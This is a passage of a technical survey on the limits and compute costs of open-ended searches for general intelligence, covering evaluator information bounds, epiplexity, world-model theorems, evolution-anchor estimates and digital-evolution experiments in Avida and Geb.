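In each round, the model can gain at most the information in S that it doesn't already have. A yes-or-no verdict provides at most one bit, and errors reduce this. If an evaluator gives the wrong verdict at random with probability e, each verdict provides at most 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits. That is one bit for a perfect evaluator, 0.53 bits for one that is right 90 per cent of the time, and 0.03 bits for one that is right 60 per cent of the time. Learning all 100 bits of the lamp's wiring therefore takes at least 100, 189 or about 3,400 verdicts, respectively.

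Random errors thus slow a search but don't stop it, so they set a budget ceiling. A consistent gap in the evaluator can set an absolute one. Suppose the evaluator tests candidates only on settings where switch 7 is down. All its verdicts are correct, but two wirings that differ only in switch 7 always get the same score, so no number of tests will show whether that switch is connected. Li and colleagues make a similar distinction between unbiased noise, which cancels out over many samples, and systematic bias, which accumulates. An evaluator that changes along with the model, like their judge, may stop supplying outside information.

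These limits concern what a search can learn from its evaluator. An evaluator that is bad at a task but judges results accurately can still help a search find programs that are good at it. In Go, the evaluator only needs to apply the rules and count points. A program that does this may play badly, but its scoring was enough to train AlphaZero. Similarly, checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

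### Information that a learner can extract

Experiments show some progress in a closed loop, although the data-processing inequality seems to rule it out. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, had a language model with four billion parameters write mathematics problems and answer each one several times. They then trained the model on the most common answer to each problem, treating it as correct. Accuracy on separate test problems rose until the fourth round, then levelled off and declined after about the ninth. An estimate of how much new material each round contained had already dropped to zero in the third round, before accuracy stopped rising.

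The early rise doesn't break the inequality, because a model can contain information that it cannot use. For example, suppose one in ten observations of the lamp is wrong. A few hundred observations still contain enough information to determine the wiring. To extract it, a learner could pick 100 observations, assume they are all right and solve the equations. About one choice in 38,000 works, so a computer can keep trying until it finds one. With 1,000 switches, about one choice in 10⁴⁶ works. Faster methods exist, but nobody knows one whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of switches.

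Zenil and colleagues make this distinction between the information present in a source and the part that a learner can reach on a finite budget. Finzi and colleagues turn it into a measure called epiplexity. Consider all programs that assign probabilities to the possible values of some data X and run within a time limit T. Let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length and the second term is the average number of bits still needed to record the data with the program's help. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure that a learner with this time limit can find. The second term measures what still looks random to it.

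Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on three of the 256 simplest cellular automata, whose rules are all equally short. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly, so there was little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress because they could not distinguish the result from random noise. Under rule 54, which produces patterns that move and collide, they kept improving slowly and learned much more structure.

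In a second experiment with rule 54, some models could work through the intermediate rows one at a time. With enough compute, these models suddenly did better than the rest, probably because they had found the rule and were applying it repeatedly. Their estimated program length dropped sharply. Models with too little compute to do this had to learn how the moving patterns behave, which takes a longer program.

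A learner with limited compute may therefore need a longer program than the one that generates its environment. AlphaZero's network is likewise longer than the Go planner, but it is fast, whereas the planner is too slow to use. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if secure cryptography is possible, epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the size of the data. They think it likely, but haven't proved, that no constant limits how far the epiplexity of data can exceed the length of the program that produced it.

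Even with unlimited compute, the structure a learner can extract from a fixed set of data is limited. If a model's error falls with the amount of training data, D, according to a power law with exponent β, the formula from Finzi and colleagues makes this limit proportional to D¹⁻ᵝ. With β = 0.3, ten times as much data contains about five times as much structure. The formula assumes that the power law continues to hold, and Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task. Like physical complexity, epiplexity measures how much a learner has acquired, regardless of what it is used for.

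### Isolated systems must repeat

A finite environment also limits how long a search can keep producing anything new. A row of w cells, each holding 0 or 1, has 2ʷ possible states. If it follows a fixed rule without outside influence, it must return to an earlier state within 2ʷ steps, after which it repeats the same cycle. In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016), Adams, Zenil and colleagues asked how part of a larger system could avoid such a cycle.

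One row of cells represented the organism and another the environment. The environment followed a fixed rule, but the organism's rule could change at every step. Each rule has eight bits, one for each pattern that three neighbouring cells can form. For each pattern present in the organism, the program flipped the corresponding bit of the organism's rule if the pattern was at least as common in the organism as in the environment. A run counted as open-ended if an organism of w cells went longer than 2ʷ steps without repeating itself and did something that no fixed rule could reproduce.

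About 1 per cent of runs were open-ended when a seven-cell organism had an environment of the same size, rising to about 5 per cent when the environment was two and a half times as large. When random numbers changed the rule, the share of open-ended runs fell from 7 per cent for three-cell organisms to less than 0.001 per cent for seven-cell organisms.

A larger environment delays repetition but doesn't prevent it, because the organism and environment together still have a finite number of states. A four-cell organism by itself would repeat within 16 steps. With its eight-bit rule and a ten-cell environment, the whole system has 2²² states, so it must repeat within about four million steps. Only an environment that never repeats, or one that keeps receiving new data from outside, removes the limit.

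This ceiling is irrelevant for realistic searches, because even a 512-bit memory has about 10¹⁵⁴ states, far more than any computer could visit. A long run without repetition also does not imply capability. A counter that adds one at every step visits all its states before repeating any, but it learns nothing.

### Other agents as environment

Much of a real organism's environment consists of other organisms. In *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, Adami, Charles Ofria and Travis Collier include the species an organism coevolves with among the things its DNA carries information about. In a search where agents compete, each agent's opponents are also part of its environment, and they change as the search proceeds.

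In a search that receives nothing from outside, even the millionth agent's shortest description can be at most about 20 bits longer than the search program, the rules of the game and the random seed together. This limit holds even though the best reply to a given opponent can be a constant number of bits more complex than the game and the opponent together, and the opponent's successor can then be a little more complex again. An arms race inside a computer can therefore make agents much better without making their shortest descriptions much longer, as happens when a program learns Go by playing itself.

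Changing opponents also make some knowledge obsolete. A defence against a past parasite still takes up space in the genome but no longer provides information about the current environment, so physical complexity may fall even while the agents get better at adapting.

Mutual influence doesn't guarantee novelty either, since two agents can be each other's environment and still settle into a short loop. Adams (2021), in *The Effects of Interaction Functions Between Two Cellular Automata*, let two rows of three cells change each other's rules. If a row's rule depended only on the other row, or on both rows in a fixed way, neither row outlasted the repetition limit. Some did when the choice of which row or rows to use was random at each step. Rows of three cells have only eight states, so this experiment is weak evidence about larger systems.

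### General agents contain world models

The results so far limit how much an agent can learn from its environment, whereas *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how much it must learn to be capable. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of the probability of each possible next state, for every state and action. It proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, its behaviour is sufficient to reconstruct such a model.

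The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door 100 times, and each push has the same probability of opening it. Before pushing, the robot turns left to bet that the door will open at most 30 times, or right to bet that it will open more than 30 times. A competent robot takes the more likely option, so its turn shows whether it expects more than 30 openings. We then repeat the bet with 31, 32 and so on until the robot switches from right to left. If it switches at 40, the door opens on about 40 per cent of pushes. We can work this out from the robot's choices even if it contains no explicit record of the number.

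For an agent that can handle goals with up to n successive parts, the error in the estimate of a probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Here δ is the failure rate relative to the best possible agent, so if δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best agent would. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 with 101 parts and 0.0075 with 10,001. The bound is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.001, the bound with 101 parts is about 0.005, which is larger than P itself, so the agent may know nothing about the event.

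The theorem requires an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent sees the full state, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. The transition probabilities must stay the same over time, and the agent must not act randomly. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues construct one that is perfect at choosing the next state but whose behaviour reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

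*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly and to environments the agent sees only in part. For random agents the failure rate must be below one half, because a robot that knows nothing about the door can toss a coin to choose left or right, then push the door as required, and win at least half as often as the best robot.

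In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models of the environment even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents performed well on average. The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

### Sealed simulations

For designers, the theorem's most useful consequence is that a sealed simulation, one that receives no outside data while it runs, limits what agents found by a search inside it can do when they first enter the real world. These agents can know about the real world only what the designers built into the simulation, such as gravity or solid objects, and by the data-processing inequality, more compute will not add to this knowledge. By the theorem, an agent that lacks an accurate model of an environment cannot be reliably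 good at long tasks there. The limit is therefore absolute, at least for tasks that depend on facts the simulation doesn't contain.

The ceiling applies only to agents that cannot learn. Suppose the simulation contains lamps with 100 switches, and a generator a few lines long gives every candidate a new random wiring. Remembering one wiring is then useless, so selection favours candidates that work out each lamp's wiring from examples. Such an agent will at first predict a real lamp no better than chance, but after about 110 observations it will nearly always have worked out the wiring.

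Information theory sets a minimum time before an agent from a sealed simulation can become competent outside. Richens and colleagues similarly note that an agent that cannot learn a good model in advance has to learn while acting, at a rate limited by how fast it can interact with the environment. If the agent needs 100 bits of information about the outside world and gets one bit per observation, it needs at least 100 observations. With a lamp that gives one observation a minute, this takes at least 100 minutes. A camera can deliver millions of bits per second, so for an agent with good senses the minimum may be too short to matter.

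Whether a simulation produces a general learner depends on its tasks. If every candidate faces the same lamp, one with built-in knowledge of the lamp's wiring does better than one that must first learn it. A method that works for lamps may also fail on other problems. But a short, sealed and entirely artificial environment can still reward learning, and the limits on what its agents know about the outside world don't prevent them from learning quickly once they enter it.

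## Natural evolution as a measure of cost

We can't tell from the theoretical results how much computation it takes to find a generally intelligent program. Natural evolution is the only open-ended search known to have produced general intelligence, and several researchers have estimated how many operations a computer would need to repeat it. Unless general intelligence evolved on Earth through exceptional luck, the estimated number of operations would be enough for a similar search.

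### Counting neurons

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) counts only the computation done by nervous systems, because engineers with electricity don't need a search to reinvent the chemistry of the cell. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons, a deliberately high figure since most small insects may have only a few thousand each. Allowing another factor of ten for birds, mammals, reptiles and small crustaceans brings the total to 10²⁵. People hardly affect this total, since before agriculture there were fewer than ten million of them, with at most one in ten million of the world's neurons.

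The cost of simulating a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations per simulated second. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million. Dividing each neuron into many connected compartments can multiply that by 10,000, while treating groups of neurons as single units can make the simple model 1,000 times cheaper. Over a billion years, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, 10²⁵ neurons would therefore require:

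| Model | Operations per neuron per second | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Many compartments | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a computer would need to perform 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second to finish the simulation in one year. (Their inputs actually give a lower end of 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶. They concluded that even another century of Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer hardware, would not close the gap.

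The best-known later estimate is the "evolution anchor" in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when it might become affordable to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, sets out her calculation. She assumes that an average of 10²¹ animals are alive at a time, each performing about 10⁴ operations per second, her estimate for a nematode, a tiny worm. Over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds this comes to 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra gave this anchor, the most demanding of the six she used, a weight of 10 per cent.

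One calculation starts from insects and the other from worms, and both give 10²⁵ operations per second of evolutionary time. But they agree only if Shulman and Bostrom's least compute-intensive model is good enough. If evolving intelligence depends on the detailed behaviour of single neurons, the total could be ten orders of magnitude higher.

### Adding the environment

Both totals leave out bodies and surroundings. Organisms evolved in the physical world, which needed no simulation, but a computer has to simulate a world to test its designs in.

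Ahuja and Schmidt review several attempts to estimate the compute needed to simulate the environment. Nuño Sempere suggested using the computer game Minecraft and a model of the Earth's atmosphere as reference points. Running the hardware throughout evolutionary history would take 5 × 10²⁷ operations for Minecraft and 4 × 10²⁹ for the atmospheric model. Adding the larger figure to 10⁴¹ increases it by less than one part in 100 billion.

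However, one copy of Minecraft could not hold 10²¹ animals. In Cotra's calculation, each animal's brain needs only 10⁴ operations per second, so simulating its surroundings with the same amount of computation would double the total. If every animal needed as much computation as a copy of Minecraft, about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second, the total would rise to 5 × 10⁴⁸ operations.

A blogger writing as Meandering Moose proposed simulating living things and their surroundings down to the atom. Ten billion people with 10²⁸ atoms each, multiplied by a million to cover other life and the environment, come to 10⁴⁴ atoms. At one operation per atom per second, the total is 10⁶⁰ operations. Ahuja and Schmidt think one operation is far too few, but they also doubt that every atom mattered.

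Ege Erdil avoided choosing a level of detail by treating the Earth as a computer with a limited energy supply. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The Earth's energy supply of about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year would be enough for about 10⁴⁷ erasures at the temperature of deep space. Erdil then allowed for the Earth's higher temperature, the many erasures behind each operation, the inefficiency of physical systems and the energy that evolution never used. These deductions left about 10³⁶ operations a year, or 10⁴⁵ in a billion years.

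Ahuja and Schmidt revised this figure by replacing the theoretical minimum with the energy that a human brain or a whole human body uses per operation. This gives 6 × 10⁴⁰ for the brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ for the body, and they propose the lower figure as a new upper bound. It is close to Cotra's 10⁴¹, but it leaves open how much computation simulating an environment would take because, as they point out, simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. The Earth's energy supply may therefore limit how much computation its organisms did without limiting how much a computer would need to imitate them.

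The estimates vary from about 10⁴⁰ to 10⁶⁰, mostly because nobody knows how realistic the environment has to be. Shulman and Bostrom consider the extreme figures unlikely to be relevant. They expect that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would work better than a copy of nature, which also rewards fast reflexes and sharp eyesight.

### What the estimate can show

If the estimate of 10⁴¹ operations is right and evolution on Earth was not unusually lucky, a similar search with that many operations would have a good chance of producing human-level intelligence. This is only an upper limit on the compute needed, so it doesn't rule out success with 10³⁰ operations.

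Shulman and Bostrom say that a more efficient search might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Starting from 10⁴¹ operations, that leaves 10³⁶, 10³¹ or 10¹⁶. The supercomputer they mention performed 10¹⁶ operations in one second. Many searches have used far more than 10¹⁶ without producing general intelligence, so that figure is implausible for searches of those kinds, although the evolutionary estimate doesn't exclude it.

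Critics of Cotra's anchor disagree about which way to correct it. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Marius Hobbhahn reduced its weight to 3 per cent because he considers evolutionary algorithms inefficient. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach, arguing that new kinds of algorithm make the compute requirements of old ones irrelevant. Jennifer Lin argued that evolution may have searched a much larger space of brain designs than the algorithms of 2020 allow. In that case, those algorithms would be a poor substitute for evolution no matter how much compute they used.

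*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, reports John Crox's finding that Cotra underestimated the annual growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. Faster growth makes any given amount of effective compute available sooner, but it doesn't change the number of operations that evolution used.

### Cheaper and dearer searches

An artificial search could use much less computation than evolution did by selecting for intelligence directly. Natural selection favours intelligence only when it helps an animal reproduce, and a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Where most animals die young, few live long enough to benefit much from learning. Much of natural selection also acts on other traits, such as defences against parasites that keep changing in response. A designer can leave out parasites and score candidates on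 reasoning alone, although the parity results show that direct scoring doesn't help if partial solutions get no credit.

Generating better variations would save more compute. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it doesn't use the effects of one mutation to predict the effects of similar ones. A program can record which changes have failed and try them less often.

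Designed environments can further reduce the compute needed. A series of tests of rising difficulty can lead a population past a local peak where natural selection might have stayed for millions of years. A test can also be short, whereas the estimates include every second of every animal's life. Most of those animals were not human ancestors. Insects, for example, affected human evolution mainly as food, pests and competitors of our ancestors, and a simpler program might fill those roles.

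Other considerations increase the resources needed. Someone has to build the environment and give the candidates simulated senses and limbs to interact with it. Using real robots would avoid simulating physics, but Shulman and Bostrom estimate that important evolutionary developments might then take millions of years to repeat. They also mention Eric Baum's argument that some of the relevant progress came before nervous systems, in the organisation of the genome. Counting from the first neurons assumes a good encoding already exists, although evolution may have taken billions of years to find it.

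### Observers see only the successes

Luck could add more than any other factor to the compute needed to repeat evolution. If only one life-bearing planet in a million produced intelligence, repeating the Earth's history once would probably not produce it. We couldn't infer these odds from our own existence because of an observation selection effect: every species that asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved.

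Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of a group of observers, here everyone who was created. Heads and tails are equally likely before you see your room number. A number from 1 to 10 is certain after heads but has a probability of only 1 per cent after tails, so seeing one makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails therefore starts out 100 times as likely as heads, and seeing a number from 1 to 10 makes the two equally likely.

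These assumptions lead to very different conclusions about evolution. Shulman and Bostrom compare a hypothesis on which most planets with life develop human-level intelligence with one on which only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Under self-sampling among intelligent species, our existence doesn't favour either hypothesis, since all such species find that evolution succeeded. Self-indication multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would overwhelm almost any evidence from biology. But by the same reasoning, anyone who gives any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom therefore also look for evidence that is informative under self-sampling without self-indication.

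Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability, is one source of evidence about how much luck intelligence required. Any intelligent species will find that intelligence evolved in its own lineage, however unlikely that was, but it need not find intelligence in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use, and crows and elephants also became intelligent separately from us. Evolving a brain like a crow's from a primitive nervous system therefore probably did not take extraordinary luck.

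This evidence does not show how hard the steps before and after that one were. The common ancestor may already have had some rare feature that made all these brains possible. Octopus and crow brains might also work in ways that evolution could not easily extend to human-level intelligence. No species other than humans has reached that level, but this is weak evidence that it is hard to reach, since the first species to do so may prevent others from evolving, as humans have done by driving many species to extinction.

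### The timing of evolutionary transitions

Intelligence took about four billion years to appear on Earth, and the brightening Sun will make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in roughly another billion. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this timing is a suspicious coincidence, because the speed of evolution is unrelated to the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should expect to have appeared early in Earth's history. If it usually takes far longer than a planet has, most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to produce it late.

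Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, turned this into a statistical model of four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. Each has a constant chance of happening per year once the previous one has happened. To assume almost nothing about the average waiting times, they began by treating every order of magnitude from about five minutes to 10¹⁹ years as equally likely. They then updated these probabilities using dates from the fossil record, correcting for the fact that observers exist only where all four transitions happened in time.

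Before the update, the model gave an 18 per cent probability that the waiting times were short enough for an Earth-like planet to have more than a 1 per cent chance of producing intelligence. After the update, this probability was 0.03 per cent. The model gave an 89 per cent probability that the chance was below one in 10²⁴, about one over the number of stars in the observable universe.

These very small chances depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Dates can rule out short waiting times, but once a waiting time far exceeds the Earth's lifetime, making it longer hardly changes the dates that observers would find. If there are three transitions and the average wait for each is at most 40 billion years, the model gives a 10 per cent probability that intelligence had more than a 10 per cent chance of evolving. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that maximum unreasonably low. They also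 acknowledge that the self-indication assumption would reverse their conclusion, and that a second independent origin would show that a transition isn't extremely rare. Multicellular life, for example, seems to have evolved more than 40 times.

Even if Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are right, an artificial search may avoid most of the unlikely transitions. A programmer can write copying, selection and recombination in a few lines of code instead of waiting for life, complex cells and sex to arise. Only the last transition, to intelligence, clearly has to happen inside the program, and it may still be hard. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention that language may have required a rare combination of mutations that were useless separately, though other researchers think it evolved gradually under selection.

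### How much luck would cost

Timing also limits how many lucky steps there can have been. Shulman and Bostrom use Robin Hanson's example of a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Three of the locks take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare attempts that succeed, these three locks all take about the same time, because none of them could have taken much longer within the hour. The time left over also tends to be about as long as the time spent on one of these locks.

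If the Earth had 5.5 billion habitable years and intelligence took 4.4 billion of them to evolve, the chance of finishing n hard steps that early, given that they were all finished within the habitable period, is (4.4/5.5)ⁿ. This is 21 per cent for seven steps and about 1 per cent for twenty, so hundreds of hard steps are very unlikely. Under the same model, probably at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

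A search that needs luck may also take less compute than the odds suggest. Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's estimate that correcting for luck would multiply the evolution anchor by at most about a million, even though he started from a model by Hanson in which only one planet in 10²⁰ produces a civilisation that spreads through space. One long run is much more useful than many short ones because the chance of completing n hard steps in time t grows in proportion to tⁿ while it remains small. With six equally hard steps, a run 2,000 times as long is roughly 10²⁰ times as likely to succeed. If a single step accounted for all the difficulty, the run would have to be 10²⁰ times as long for the same gain. Erdil also notes that the anchor may need no correction if the abilities that matter all appeared in the last ten million years, since that period probably contained no hard step.

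### Evolution repeated in the laboratory

Nobody can rerun the history of life, but since 1988 Richard Lenski has been running evolution side by side in twelve populations of *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, that descend from nearly identical ancestors. Every day, researchers move one per cent of each population to fresh liquid with a little glucose, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations before the food runs out. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which they can later revive to compete with its descendants. They measure fitness as the ratio of the two competitors' growth rates.

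*Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski, 2013) fitted two curves to fitness measured over 50,000 generations. One was a hyperbola, w = 1 + at/(t + b), which levels off at 1 + a. The other was a power law, w = (1 + bt)ᵃ, which slows down but never stops rising. The power law fitted better. It also predicted later generations better when both curves were fitted only to earlier ones. A 2015 follow-up extended the measurements to 60,000 generations and found the same result.

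The fitted curve has no ceiling, but it rises very slowly. Its exponent a is a little under 0.1, so making the experiment ten times as long raises fitness by only about a quarter. After 50,000 generations the bacteria were about 1.7 times as fit as their ancestors, and the curve predicts about 4.7 times after 2.5 billion generations. The power law cannot hold forever, since no bacterium can divide infinitely fast. The data show only that any ceiling is too far away to detect. The same question about fitting curves arises with digital organisms.

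The experiment had passed 75,000 generations when it moved to Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory in Texas in 2022. In 2024 Couce, Limdi and colleagues reported the effects of mutations that disrupted individual genes in the ancestor and in later generations. The share of harmful mutations had changed little over 50,000 generations, but strongly beneficial ones had become much rarer, which is consistent with the slowing growth in fitness.

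Average fitness is less useful for predicting new abilities, and even a perfect forecast of it would not have shown that one of the twelve populations would evolve the ability to use a new food. The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. None of the populations could use it for more than 30,000 generations, until one evolved the ability. When the researchers revived frozen samples from that population, only bacteria from generation 20,000 or later evolved it again, apparently because an earlier mutation had served as a stepping stone.

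## Experiments that vary population and genome size

Digital organisms are programs or simulated animals that reproduce and mutate inside a computer. Experimenters can set both their population size and their maximum genome length, whereas a biologist can change the size of a bacterial population but cannot set a maximum length for its genomes. Researchers have used digital organisms to see what happens when one limit changes and the others stay fixed.

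### Raising two limits in Geb

Geb is a simulated two-dimensional world in which each agent has a neural network that develops according to its genes. The experimenter does not score the agents. They move about and interact, and their networks' behaviour determines which leave offspring. Following, fighting, fleeing and mimicry have evolved there.

In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon varied the limits on population and on neurons per agent. The world was 10, 20, 40 or 80 units long, so the maximum population ranged from 100 to 6,400 agents, and each agent could have at most 20, 40, 80 or 160 neurons. He ran each of the 16 combinations 20 times and averaged the complexity of the most complex agent alive between time steps two million and three million.

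Complexity here means the number of different genes that take part in building an agent's network, and the averages all stayed below 18. An agent with 14 active genes need not be better at anything than one with seven. Channon says Geb's behaviour is hard to interpret, and nobody has been able to describe much of what its later agents can do beyond the early behaviours.

When Channon raised only one limit, complexity levelled off. When he raised both, it kept growing, by about the same amount for each doubling. The simplest function that behaves like this is the smaller of two numbers, and he used a smooth version of it:

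softmin(x, y) = −ln(e⁻ˣ + e⁻ʸ).

With x = ln L for the world length and y = ln M for the neuron limit, this simplifies to ln(LM/(L + M)). The fitted complexity is a + b ln(LM/(L + M)), where the data determine a and b. (For world length alone, he fitted a slightly different version.) Starting from L = M = 20, the formula gives:

| World length L | Neuron limit M | LM/(L + M) | Complexity minus a |
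|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 2.30b |
| 20 | 40 | 13.3 | 2.59b |
| 20 | 80 | 16 | 2.77b |
| 20 | 160 | 17.8 | 2.88b |
| 20 | none | 20 | 3.00b |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 3.00b |

Each doubling of both limits raises complexity by 0.69b, the same increase as removing one limit entirely.

Each doubling of both limits allows four times as many agents with twice as many neurons each, so a full world needs at least eight times as much computation per time step. Ten doublings would multiply the computation by about a billion but add only 6.9b to complexity. Channon expects logarithmic growth to be enough for more complex behaviour than anyone has yet seen in artificial life, but almost certainly not for anything comparable to nature in a feasible time.

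The two levelling-off results also rule out some uninteresting explanations. If a higher neuron limit merely let useless genes accumulate, raising it alone would have prevented the levelling off. A larger population has a more extreme maximum just because it contains more individuals, but if that were the whole explanation, raising the world length alone would have prevented the levelling off.

In *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, Channon describes an earlier test that Geb had passed. The experimenter runs a "shadow" population alongside the real one, with births and deaths at the same times, but picks the shadow's parents and dead at random. A gene counts as adaptive to the extent that it persists longer in the real population than in the shadow. Geb kept producing new adaptive genes, and Channon knew of no other self-contained artificial system that had passed.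 The most detailed evidence on how these limits interact therefore comes from one program, Geb.

### Predicted ceilings in Avida

Avida is a system whose organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. The experimenter can reward a program for performing a task by giving it extra processor time, which lets it reproduce faster.

*The Boundedness Illusion* (Wiser, Dolson and colleagues, 2018) tested whether early progress in Avida reveals a ceiling. The researchers started ten populations from the same ancestor and rewarded 77 logic tasks, such as reporting whether two inputs are both true. After 200,000 generations, they fitted the two curves from the *E. coli* study, a hyperbola with a ceiling and a power law without one, to the logarithm of each population's fitness. The power law had fitted the bacteria better.

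In Avida the hyperbola fit better in all ten populations. On the scale that Wiser and colleagues used to compare the fits, a difference of 10 counts as very strong evidence, and the differences ranged from 3,150 to 17,224. The differences are so large partly because the method treats 10,000 successive measurements of one population as independent.

Wiser and colleagues then used the most common program from each population to start ten new runs of another 200,000 generations. If the predicted ceilings were real, none of these 100 runs should have passed them, but 17 did, from five of the ten populations. In the worst failure, the hyperbola predicted that fitness would never exceed about 2⁴⁸ times the ancestor's, but the best run reached about 2⁷³. The population that run came from had hardly improved for more than 100,000 generations.

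They also give a logical argument against the ceilings. All ten populations descend from one ancestor through chains of programs that could reproduce. If mutations can be reversed, such a chain connects any member of one population to any member of another. So if one population has already exceeded the ceiling predicted for another, that ceiling cannot be absolute. Since the ten predictions differed, at most one could be correct.

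Plateaus are weak evidence here because progress comes in rare, large jumps. Learning a new task can double a program's fitness, and a program that repeats the task in a loop can collect the reward up to ten times, multiplying its fitness by as much as 2¹⁰. If such jumps arrived at random, once every 200,000 generations on average, about 61 per cent of populations would go 100,000 generations without one. With 95 per cent confidence, a flat stretch of that length rules out only average waits shorter than about 33,000 generations. Smaller gains are also hard to see on a graph scaled to show jumps of this size. In the group with the worst failure, four runs that looked flat had changed by between −2 and +35 per cent.

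The other 83 runs stayed below their predicted ceilings. Wiser and colleagues reply that one counterexample is enough to refute a supposedly permanent limit, and that the 83 runs had only doubled the time. They are right about absolute ceilings, but the hyperbola did fairly well as a forecast for twice the budget. In five of the ten populations, even the bounded curve overestimated how fast fitness would rise. A designer planning a search could reasonably use such a curve to guess the likely outcome. But a ceiling that fails in one run out of six is of little use as a safety limit, especially if other people can repeat the search many times and need only one success.

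### Small and large populations

LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, found that a larger population does not always help, although Channon's results might suggest that it does. They ran 100 Avida populations at each of four sizes (10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000). Every population started from a 15-instruction program and evolved for 250,000 generations. They rewarded nine logic tasks and measured complexity as the number of different tasks that the fittest program could perform.

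The smallest and largest populations evolved the longest genomes, with a median of 35 instructions in populations of ten and 36 in populations of 10,000. The populations of ten evolved to perform a median of four tasks, compared with one in those of 1,000 and 10,000 and none in those of 100. A population of 10,000 produces 2.5 billion offspring in that time and a population of ten produces 2.5 million, so the largest populations had a worse median result than the smallest despite a thousand times as many trials.

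The small and large populations evolved longer genomes in different ways. In these very short programs, about 80 per cent of inserted instructions are fatal, and most of the others slow reproduction by at least 10 per cent. In a population of ten, a slightly harmful insertion can spread through the whole population by chance, and later mutations can turn the extra instructions into something useful. In a population of 10,000, selection removes harmful insertions, but there are enough births for a rare beneficial insertion to occur.

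Of the 100 populations of ten organisms, 47 died out as harmful mutations accumulated by chance in their growing genomes, so the median of four tasks covers only the survivors. Longer genomes also had more mutations, which sped up evolution. When LaBar and Adami held the number of mutations per genome constant, no population died out and the median for populations of ten fell to two tasks, still the highest for any population size. When they made deletions nine times as common as insertions, small populations lost their advantage completely.

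Something similar can happen in living bacteria. In *Heterogeneous Adaptive Trajectories of Small Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes*, Rozen, Habets and colleagues (2008) grew small and large populations on simple and complex mixtures of nutrients. Small populations did worse on the simple mixture, but on the complex one they followed more varied paths, and some became fitter than the large populations. In the large populations, the mutation with the biggest immediate benefit nearly always spread.

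Anyone setting a bound therefore cannot assume that a small population is safer than a large one, and also has to consider how a search divides its population. With the computing power for 10,000 programs, a designer could run a thousand separate populations of ten, lose almost half of them and keep the best survivor.

### Self-copying programs from random bytes

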